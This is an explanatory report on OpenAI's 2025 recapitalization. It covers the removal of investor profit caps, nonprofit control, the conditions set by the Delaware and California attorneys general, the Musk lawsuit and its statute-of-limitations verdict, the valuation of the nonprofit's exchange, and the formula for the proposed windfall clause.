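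*Not for Private Gain* accepted that the old structure put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, but argued that this was intentional. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI built it. Winning investors and staff from rivals would serve that purpose only indirectly, and only if the world would be better off with OpenAI ahead. The letter also warned that removing the caps could lead to a "massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders.

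### Who controls OpenAI and who gets the excess

Control of the company and the claim to profits above the caps are separate rights, and the restructuring treated them differently.

| | Who controls the business | Who receives profits above the old caps |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 structure | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Plan of December 2024 | The PBC's own board | All shareholders |
| Plan of May 2025 | The nonprofit | All shareholders |
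| Closing in October 2025 | The nonprofit, which appoints and removes the PBC's directors | All shareholders, including the nonprofit with about 26% |

The open letter had already objected that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked its capital structure, but not why simplifying it required an end to nonprofit control. The outcome supports this objection, since the nonprofit kept control and SoftBank still made its full investment. Lovely had predicted in May that investors would accept continued nonprofit control and not ask for their money back, because the caps would be removed.

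Public critics focused more on control of OpenAI than on the caps. In their May update, the signatories left the caps out of their main argument to focus on whether OpenAI would still have an enforceable duty to put its mission first. They wrote that they did not mean to minimize the loss of the caps, which could transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. In October, Lovely called the result a win on governance relative to the earlier proposal, but an "enormous loss on the profit caps". He noted that the press and the public had mostly treated it as a victory for OpenAI's opponents.

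The nonprofit also has less control than before. It used to own the entity that managed the for-profit, and the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit now chooses the PBC's directors, who must put the mission first on safety and security but can weigh shareholders' interests on other matters. The two boards are also almost identical. As of September 2026, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's safety and security committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the PBC's, according to Not for Private Gain (2026).

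Still, the nonprofit has used some of its remaining power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. The power to delay a model does not restore the nonprofit's old claim on profits. If OpenAI Group pays a dividend on its ordinary shares, the Foundation receives the same amount per share as any other stockholder, however large the profits become.

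## Who could have stopped OpenAI from removing the cap?

OpenAI set its caps in private agreements with investors and employees. The for-profit's operating agreement, which defined the nonprofit's powers over the company, was not public either, as Not for Private Gain pointed out in May 2025. Outsiders therefore could not check what amending a cap required. The caps were legally binding, as Altman had told Congress, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it.

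### Who could amend the agreements

If OpenAI raises an investor's cap from 100 to 120 times the investment, the investor gains at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit therefore had the clearest financial reason to refuse such a change. It also had the power to refuse, since it wholly owned OpenAI GP, the company that managed the for-profit.

However, the nonprofit also needed the for-profit to raise money. Whenever investors asked for better terms, the same board had to both defend the nonprofit's claim to returns above the cap and keep the business funded.

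Documents from the employees' side show that few people had to agree to a change. Staff held interests through a separate company, Aestas, LLC (2023), which OpenAI GP also managed. Altman signed Aestas's April 2023 agreement both as OpenAI GP's chief executive and for the members, because OpenAI GP was their attorney-in-fact and could sign on their behalf. Microsoft and the other large investors presumably signed their own agreements, but they had little reason to object to higher caps for themselves.

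Charity law also gave some protection to profits above the cap. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly two stakes in the for-profit. One was a capped stake the nonprofit received in 2019 in return for assets it had transferred, and the other was the residual claim.

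A charity cannot give its assets away to investors, but it can exchange them for something of fair value. OpenAI presented the recapitalization as such an exchange. Anyone trying to stop the recapitalization would have had to show that it was unfair to the nonprofit or contrary to the nonprofit's purpose, and would also have needed standing, the legal right to bring that case.

### The nonprofit's board

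The board could have stopped the exchange by voting against it. Its directors owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission and to the public, not to investors. Not for Private Gain argued in its first letter that, under Delaware law, a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose or assets is not binding, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

The board approved the exchange. By May 2025 it had been considering the company's structure for a year, according to OpenAI's letter. Recent investments already depended on the change, so refusing it would have put that funding at risk.

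The letter lists eight independent directors, among them Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Whether they had anyone to argue the nonprofit's side is less clear. Nadella testified in 2026 that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March of that year, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. He ran an investor, so he may not have known. But a board without its own staff has to get most of its information from the managers of the business it is supposed to control.

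### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the strongest legal position of anyone outside OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets.

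Both attorneys general chose to negotiate. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. A year later she issued a statement of no objection, and her office published a list of the commitments she had secured. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025).

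| | Delaware's published conditions | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit has these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, "Class N" |
| Safety | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The committee can halt a release, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions |
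| Assets | The nonprofit gets access to the PBC's research, technology and staff | The PBC provides reasonable access free of charge, and the exchange must be "fair or reasonable" financially to the nonprofit |
| Notice to the attorney general | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California |
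| Profit cap | No mention | No mention |

California also secured regular meetings with OpenAI and the right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense when the state reviews a major change. But the 21-day notice requirement does not cover changes to how the PBC divides its profits.

California's memorandum comes closest to addressing the cap in the requirement that the exchange be "fair or reasonable." Jennings likewise wrote that she had wanted the nonprofit to get fair financial treatment. Both offices seem to have treated the nonprofit's lost claim as a question of price. That is natural for officials who supervise charities, because a charity that receives full value for an asset is no poorer. But the cap also limited investors' gains, and no payment to the nonprofit could replace that limit.

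The memorandum protects the nonprofit's control better than the old structure protected its claim to the excess, but it has a similar weakness, because the nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares. The attorney general would probably get notice first. Because most of the directors also sit on the PBC's board, California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties to each organization. The trainers are outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

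Both attorneys general only agreed not to object to the transaction, though OpenAI has since told a court that they "approved" it. California's promise depends on OpenAI having provided accurate and complete information, so the state could still act if OpenAI turned out to have withheld something important.

Critics were divided about the result. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

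### Former staff, competitors and the public

Former employees knew the structure well but had no general right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that nine of them were among the more than 30 people who signed the April 2025 open letter. A group of former employees also submitted a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit.

Staff who still held units had two financial reasons to stay quiet. They would gain if their own caps disappeared, and under the Aestas, LLC agreement, departing members would lose all their units unless they signed a general release of claims against the company and its other members within 60 days. The clause does not mention claims against the nonprofit, but few people would want to risk millions of dollars to find out whether it covered such claims.

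Competitors can sue over harm to their own business. Musk's AI company, xAI, joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff, and the original 26 claims included one antitrust claim and two false advertising claims. The judge dismissed all three. They were poorly suited to defending the cap anyway, because a competitor has no right to the nonprofit's share of OpenAI's profits.

The nonprofit is meant to benefit the public, but generally only the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce that interest. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked both attorneys general to consider dissolving the nonprofit. If they would not, it wanted the for-profit's payment to go to new, independent charities.

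That proposal would have separated the owner of the money from the people who ran the company, but neither attorney general adopted it. After the deal, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless they kept some legal interest in it. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would mean that OpenAI had to use the money for a particular charitable purpose and that he could enforce this.

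In a motion filed in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had donated to two donor-advised funds and to an organization that collected gifts for OpenAI, rather than to OpenAI directly. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donors can only recommend where the money goes. OpenAI also argued that his gifts carried no specific restrictions, and that under California law even a direct donor would have had no standing to sue.

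Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's own claims proceed but dismissed those he had brought on behalf of the nonprofit. At an early stage she accepted that he could sue as a settlor, the person who sets up a trust, and in January 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion. The parties were still arguing about donors' rights after the trial had begun. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations. Musk argued that solicitation would entitle him to enforce the donations' purpose.

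Whether the claim belonged to a donor or to the charity affected who would get the money. According to OpenAI (2026), Musk originally wanted the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert based the amount on how much of the value of the nonprofit's stake he attributed to Musk's gifts. If Musk had won on those terms, the charity he said he was defending would have lost much of its wealth.

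On April 7, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed course and asked that any money go to the nonprofit (*Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, 2026). By May, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he was seeking up to $150 billion from Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, as well as the removal of both executives and the reversal of the restructuring. Reversing the restructuring would presumably have brought back the capped interests. OpenAI objected that Musk was once again suing on the nonprofit's behalf, and that California law allows only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal.

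Musk testified at trial that investments in OpenAI's for-profit in 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him because the investors' returns were capped, Piedmont Exedra reported. This testimony supported his complaint about what came later, but made it harder to argue that creating a for-profit was wrong in itself.

Microsoft no longer has a cap on its returns, but JBizNews reports that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are still capped at $38 billion. That cap keeps money in OpenAI's business but does not give the nonprofit a claim to profits above a set level.

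On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the case in August 2024. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict immediately and dismissed his claims.

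The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form showed answers only to questions about the time limits. Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the Daily Journal that he thought his side would have won if the jury had reached the trust claim, but a losing lawyer would be expected to say that. The verdict is not evidence for either side on the trust claim.

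Time limits would hardly have hindered a claim against the 2025 exchange itself, because it closed more than a year after Musk sued. In November 2024, he asked the court to block an early version of the plan, and the judge refused. According to OpenAI, he did not try again when he learned the revised terms in September 2025, and he did not amend his complaint after the deal closed. Musk's expert, Schizer, said in a deposition that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. So the only lawsuit to reach trial was mostly about events before OpenAI removed the caps.

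Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. No decision was public by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because Musk's deadline to sue was a factual question and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. If the appeals court revives the case, Musk will still have to establish that a donor in his position can enforce a charity's purpose.

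## Did the nonprofit gain or lose when the cap was exchanged for shares?

Judging by the public figures, the nonprofit probably gave up more than it received, but this depends on how large the capped claims were and how fast they were growing. It gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to further shares if stated conditions are met. The exchange leaves it better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. Musk's case ended because he sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

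### The shares and the warrant

When the deal closed in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI.

The warrant gives the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. That would take growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the nonprofit gets more equity the further the share price is above that price when the warrant expires. Suppose the set price is $1,000 and the share price ends at $1,500. If the warrant pays out in shares, the nonprofit gets $500 worth for each share the warrant covers, or a third of a share. If the price ends at $1,001, it gets almost nothing.

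The Information reported more generous terms. Citing a person involved in the discussions, it wrote that the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion, about ten times the 2025 figure. Both accounts can be right only if the nonprofit may buy shares for well below their price at that valuation. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant provides, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out.

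At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times report, and *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the rights as warrants. The total of $167 billion made the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States by assets. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

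The filing also allows a rough guess at the warrant's size. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $539 billion, and the warrant was worth about 5% of that. Under the standard formula for pricing options, with a 4% interest rate, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times its current price is worth about a fifth of the current price if yearly volatility is 40%, and about half if it is 60%. The warrant would then cover between a tenth and a quarter of OpenAI's shares, though OpenAI may have used a different method or a lower purchase price.

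The nonprofit's percentage has since fallen. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and put the nonprofit's stake at over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). A 26% stake before that round would be about 22.6% after it. OpenAI's figure implies slightly less, perhaps 21% or 22%. If new investors pay a fair price, the nonprofit is no poorer, because it owns a smaller share of a company with more cash. In May, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in the Musk trial that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

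The warrant's condition depends on the share price, so issuing new shares makes it harder to tell from headline valuations whether the condition has been met. With about 15% more shares after the February round, a tenfold share price would value the company at about $5.75 trillion instead of $5 trillion.

### What each claim pays

Call V the total that OpenAI will ever pay out to its owners, and C the sum of all the capped claims. Under the old structure, the nonprofit received whatever was left once everyone else had reached their caps, so its claim paid

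max(0, V − C).

A 26% stake pays 0.26V, while the old claim pays V − C. The two are equal when V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C. Above that point, the old claim pays more.

This comparison assumes that the nonprofit received nothing before the caps were met, that OpenAI never issued more shares or took on more capped investors, and that the warrant is worth nothing. It also treats a dollar in 2045 as equal to a dollar today.

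The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated C at about $272 billion, as cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low, but it is close to the figures from the Musk lawsuit. At that estimate, the break-even point is about $368 billion.

| Outcome | Total paid out (V) | Old claim | 26% stake |
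|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $100 billion | 0 | $26 billion |
| Low | $272 billion | 0 | $71 billion |
| Break-even | $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| Middle | $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| High | $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Extreme | $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The last row comes from Lovely, who applied the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Mowshowitz quotes the calculation and calls it "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the company. It still shows what happens to the two claims when V is very large.

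The nonprofit can lose an unlimited amount from the exchange but can gain at most $71 billion, which happens if OpenAI pays out exactly enough to satisfy the capped claims.

The old claim resembled a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. On the day it expires, an option to buy a house for $300,000 is worth nothing if the house is worth $250,000, and $700,000 if the house is worth $1 million. The nonprofit in effect had the right to all of OpenAI's future payouts once others had received C. Most AI startups never pay out $272 billion, and if OpenAI had become only a moderately successful software company, the nonprofit would have controlled it but received almost no money. A share has no such threshold, so the nonprofit can receive money from it even if OpenAI is only moderately successful.

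### Rising caps, new investors and delay

The least important omission above is the nonprofit's 2% of profits during the earlier stage, which was worth about $6 billion in total. Most of the other simplifications make the old claim look better than it was.

The reported 20% annual rise in the caps has the largest effect. If it compounded and applied to every capped claim, C would reach about $677 billion after five increases, $1.7 trillion after ten and $4.2 trillion after 15. The break-even point would rise from $368 billion to $915 billion, then $2.3 trillion, then $5.7 trillion. After 15 increases, a company that paid out $5 trillion would still give the nonprofit more through its shares than through the old claim. If each increase were instead 20% of the original cap, the break-even point after 15 increases would be about $1.5 trillion.

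New investors would also have been a problem under the old caps. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 by selling shares, which reduced the nonprofit's stake by about an eighth. Raising the same money under fivefold caps would have put another $550 billion ahead of the nonprofit and roughly tripled C. The old structure protected the nonprofit's claim well in a company that needed $10 billion to build AGI, as OpenAI estimated in 2019, but badly in one that needed hundreds of billions.

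When profits are modest, shares also have the advantage of paying sooner. Suppose OpenAI pays out $20 billion a year for 30 years, $600 billion in all, and the caps stay fixed at $272 billion. The old claim pays $328 billion and the 26% stake only $156 billion, but the old claim pays nothing until the fourteenth year. If the nonprofit discounts future payments at 10% a year, the old claim is worth about $43 billion today and the stake about $49 billion. At $100 billion a year, payouts reach the caps within three years, so the delay hardly matters.

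The warrant works in the nonprofit's favor, adding to its shares in the outcomes where the exchange cost it most. If the company is worth $10 trillion in 2040, the 26% stake is worth $2.6 trillion, ignoring any new shares. If the warrant lets the nonprofit buy between a tenth and a quarter of the shares at ten times the 2025 price, it adds between $0.5 trillion and $1.25 trillion. The old claim would have been worth $9.7 trillion with fixed caps, or $5.8 trillion with 15 compounding increases. So the warrant recovers part of the loss in extreme outcomes, but probably not most of it.

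### The dispute over a fair price

The nonprofit could give up its claim only in exchange for fair value. Taylor promised that in any restructuring the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" (Fortune, 2024).

Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether full value for the nonprofit was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI was reportedly planning to give it a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the company's $157 billion valuation. A year later the nonprofit got 26%, so nearly all of the increase in its stake's value from $37.5 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

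The main public clue to the nonprofit's share of profits at the time was a tax filing in which OpenAI stated that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law program at UCLA, thought this probably meant that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. From this, Transformer calculated a ceiling of $78.5 billion. The filing is weak evidence, because the nonprofit's share depended on the stage of the payment order, and a form about current entitlements might reflect only an early stage.

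Lawyers also disagreed about whether the price had to include anything for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that no rule required a separate payment for it. Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, believed the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to charitable purposes. Buyers typically pay 20–30% extra for control of a company, and occasionally as much as 70%, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, Obsolete put the value of control at $60 billion to $210 billion.

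In early 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and promised to match any higher bid. The offer was about 32% of a $300 billion valuation. It is hard to compare with the final deal, in which the nonprofit accepted a smaller percentage but kept formal control, which Musk's group would have taken. The nonprofit also lost some rights that nobody has priced. Not For Private Gain lists one that the final deal did not preserve, the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it.

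Microsoft's side of the exchange is easier to judge, and it clearly did well. Its new shares were worth more than its capped claims could have paid at their 2025 level, and the shares' value had no upper limit. To collect the capped sums, Microsoft would also have had to wait for profits that OpenAI was not yet making. The caps would have kept rising during that wait, which weakens the comparison.

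The option-pricing formula gives a rough value for the nonprofit's side. The table below assumes a company worth $500 billion in October 2025, a C of $272 billion, a single payout after ten years and an interest rate of 4%. Volatility measures how much the company's value typically swings in a year.

| Value of the old claim in October 2025 | Volatility of 40% | Volatility of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Caps stay fixed | $359 billion | $404 billion |
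| Caps compound at 20% a year | $134 billion | $254 billion |

The nonprofit received about $157 billion, counting the warrant at its year-end value. That is less than half of what it gave up if the caps were fixed, and between 62% and 117% if they compounded. All four estimates of what it gave up are probably somewhat high, because they leave out the claims of investors who joined after 2023 and assume the company pays out all at once, when a real company would do so over decades. They also rely on a market price set by investors who expected the caps to be removed.

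Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a plausible case for over $500 billion. The first figure is close to the high-volatility estimate for a fixed cap. The second cannot be right at October 2025 prices because, as he acknowledges in a correction, the $500 billion valuation included the nonprofit's share. The nonprofit kept $130 billion of that, so it cannot have lost more than $370 billion. The loss could be larger only if the market was undervaluing OpenAI, which he seems to believe. He argues that most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from scenarios where profits exceed $1 trillion.

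The critics' case depends on those extreme outcomes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the nonprofit was "already entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows" and had given away tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It cited Brockman's statement that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world. That would have been true only in the extreme outcomes, where the nonprofit's share fell from nearly everything to about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant adds.

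Mowshowitz also disputes that the nonprofit had to accept these terms. He argues that new investors may have needed uncapped shares, but that this was no reason to lift the caps on investments OpenAI had already received. He also doubts the threat that investors would demand their money back, since those who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion were unlikely to want refunds at a valuation of $500 billion. SoftBank had agreed to buy at a valuation of $260 billion, so by October it also had strong reason to complete the purchase. The nonprofit's board probably had more bargaining power than it used, although OpenAI did need future funding rounds.

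### Money before AGI

OpenAI says the nonprofit now has wealth it can use. Taylor wrote that the recapitalization gave it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, it might have waited decades for its first large payment. If the nonprofit wants to fund research on AI's risks, a dollar in 2026 could easily be worth more than several dollars after the most dangerous systems exist. The nonprofit can also sell shares or borrow against them, which would be hard to do with a claim whose value depends on private contracts and profits above $272 billion.

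OpenAI supported this argument when it warned its early investors that it may be hard to know what role money will play in a world with AGI. If money matters much less by then, the nonprofit did well to trade the largest payouts for smaller ones now. But the outcomes with the largest payouts are also those in which AI has moved a great deal of income from workers to shareholders. A charity with a claim to nearly all of OpenAI's profits could then have redistributed money on a scale that no other charity could. Anyone who adopted a profit cap because AI might shift income in this way should weigh these outcomes heavily.

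The nonprofit has been slow to use its wealth. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning reducing AI's risks and increasing its benefits. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. According to 凤凰网, by December it had approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. A billion dollars is a lot for a charity that had $14 million at the start of 2025, but it is about 0.6% of the assets in the tax filing. Much of the case for early money depends on how much the nonprofit spends before AGI arrives.

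OpenAI also argues that the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. At closing, Microsoft owned slightly more shares, so this depends on the warrant paying out or on Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the nonprofit's. The claim is also much weaker than the one it replaced, because a holder of 26% can be the largest beneficiary while three-quarters of the gains go to others.

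### What OpenAI has not disclosed about the caps

The most important missing fact is how the caps grew. Judge Gonzalez Rogers confirmed the 20% increase only for Microsoft's 2023 investment. If all the caps compounded at that rate, the exchange may have been close to fair, because the nonprofit's old claim was losing value every year. If the increase applied only to some claims, or did not compound, the nonprofit almost certainly gave up far more than it received. A contract could also apply the increase only to the unpaid part of a cap, which would slow the growth once OpenAI started making payments.

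The total in October 2025 is also unknown. The public estimates of about $250 billion to $275 billion describe agreements from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars after that. The later investors may not have had caps. In May 2025, Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that "until recently" every investor's cash flows had a cap, which suggests that some no longer did. Investors without caps would have shared the excess with the nonprofit. If they were due a fifth of everything above C, the break-even point would rise only from $368 billion to about $403 billion, but the old claim would pay a fifth less in every outcome above C.

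The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously. Its independent financial advisers and a separate adviser to Delaware's attorney general valued the exchange, but neither valuation is public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). A public version of the filing would normally describe the warrant and the largest shareholdings. It might include little about the old caps, because OpenAI has already replaced them.

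## How would a windfall clause calculate and distribute donations?

Under the windfall clause proposed in 2020, a formula called the windfall function would determine a firm's donation. Anyone could calculate the amount from the firm's published accounts and an estimate of gross world product (GWP). By contrast, OpenAI set its caps in private contracts, so outsiders could only estimate what its nonprofit was due. The 2020 report offers one version of the function as an illustration and says the best version might look very different. Its suggestions about who should receive the money are even more tentative.

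### The formula

O’Keefe and colleagues wanted the formula to meet six aims:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check whether a firm has paid what it owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the donation depends on the size of the world economy.
- **Adequacy:** the donation is large enough to make a real difference to problems such as unemployment and inequality.
- **Pre-windfall commitment:** a firm starts making small payments before its profits reach windfall size.
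- **Incentive alignment:** a firm always keeps more money if it earns more.
- **Competitiveness:** a firm that has signed can still compete with firms that have not.

Some of these aims conflict, since adequacy calls for high rates and competitiveness for low ones. The report's compromise is a set of brackets like those of an income tax. The last column below converts the brackets to dollars, using the International Monetary Fund's projection of $123.6 trillion for GWP in 2026.

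| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | Bracket in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $123.6 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $123.6 billion to $1.24 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.4 trillion |

The rates are marginal, so each applies only to the profits within its bracket. A firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP pays nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the last 1%. Its donation is 0.009% + 0.2% = 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profits.

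If the 20% rate applied to all of a firm's profits as soon as they passed 1% of GWP, the donation would jump from about $11 billion to $247 billion. A firm near that threshold would keep more money by staying just below it. With marginal rates, an extra dollar of profit never adds more than 50 cents to the donation.

The report's second example, which is also the basis for the cost estimate discussed earlier, is a firm that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, again just under 10% of its profits. Americans gave less than that to charity in 2018, $428 billion.

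If p is a firm's profits as a percentage of GWP, its donation D, also as a percentage of GWP, is:

- D = 0 when p is at most 0.1
- D = 0.01 × (p − 0.1) when p is between 0.1 and 1
- D = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) when p is between 1 and 10
- D = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) when p is above 10

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits in 2026 dollars | Donation | Donation as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
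| 0.5% | $618 billion | $4.9 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.24 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.47 trillion | $258 billion | 10.5% |
| 5% | $6.18 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |
| 20% | $24.7 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 34.0% |

Most of the money comes from the 20% bracket. A firm whose profits double from 1% to 2% of GWP owes 23 times as much. A firm is very unlikely to reach the top bracket, because one that keeps a fifth of its sales as profit would need sales equal to half of GWP.

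The report's rates are ones that firms already know. Large American companies typically give about 1% of their pre-tax profits to charity, and 20% is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that a firm in the top bracket would have so little competition left that a 50% rate would not hold it back much.

The formula needs two inputs, profits and GWP, and both are open to some dispute. The profit figure would come from the firm's consolidated accounts, which include its subsidiaries. The GWP figure would come from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. The contract would also have to specify whether to adjust GWP for price differences between countries. The adjustment makes world output in 2017 about 50% larger, and using it would raise every threshold by the same proportion.

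The report also lists ways to change the formula. One is to base donations on a company's stock market value, which managers cannot push down without upsetting shareholders, although a firm might then owe money in a year without profits. Another is to donate shares instead of cash. A nonprofit could hold bonds that convert into shares only if the firm earns windfall profits. OpenAI's 2025 warrant works similarly, but it depends on a tenfold rise in the share price rather than on profits as a percentage of world output.

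### The cost of signing early

The $649 million estimate assumes that the firm owes $488.12 billion every year forever, starting in 2060. The first payment comes 41 years after 2019, so its 2019 value is $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹, or about $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth nine-tenths of the one before, so all the payments together are worth ten times the first, or $64.9 billion. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of a windfall gives $649 million.

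Without discounting, the expected donation would be $4.9 billion a year from 2060. The table uses the report's method to show how this estimate changes with the discount rate and the chance of a windfall.

| Discount rate | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.9 billion | $119 billion | $596 billion |
| 10% | $649 million | $6.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| 15% | $42 million | $416 million | $2.1 billion |

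Halving the discount rate makes the clause about 18 times as expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 10% because it was roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, the return their investors and lenders expect. That rate is probably too high, because a cost of capital normally includes inflation and the $488 billion is in constant 2010 dollars. If inflation is 2%, the inflation-adjusted rate is about 8%, and the estimate rises to $2 billion.

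The estimate also goes out of date. A firm that signed in 2026 would be seven years closer to 2060, so its cost would be about $1.4 billion even with the same odds. The 2060 date comes from a survey in which AI researchers' median guess for when AI would outperform humans at every economically relevant task was 2061. A firm that expected a 10% chance of the same profits starting in 2040 would face a cost of about $112 billion.

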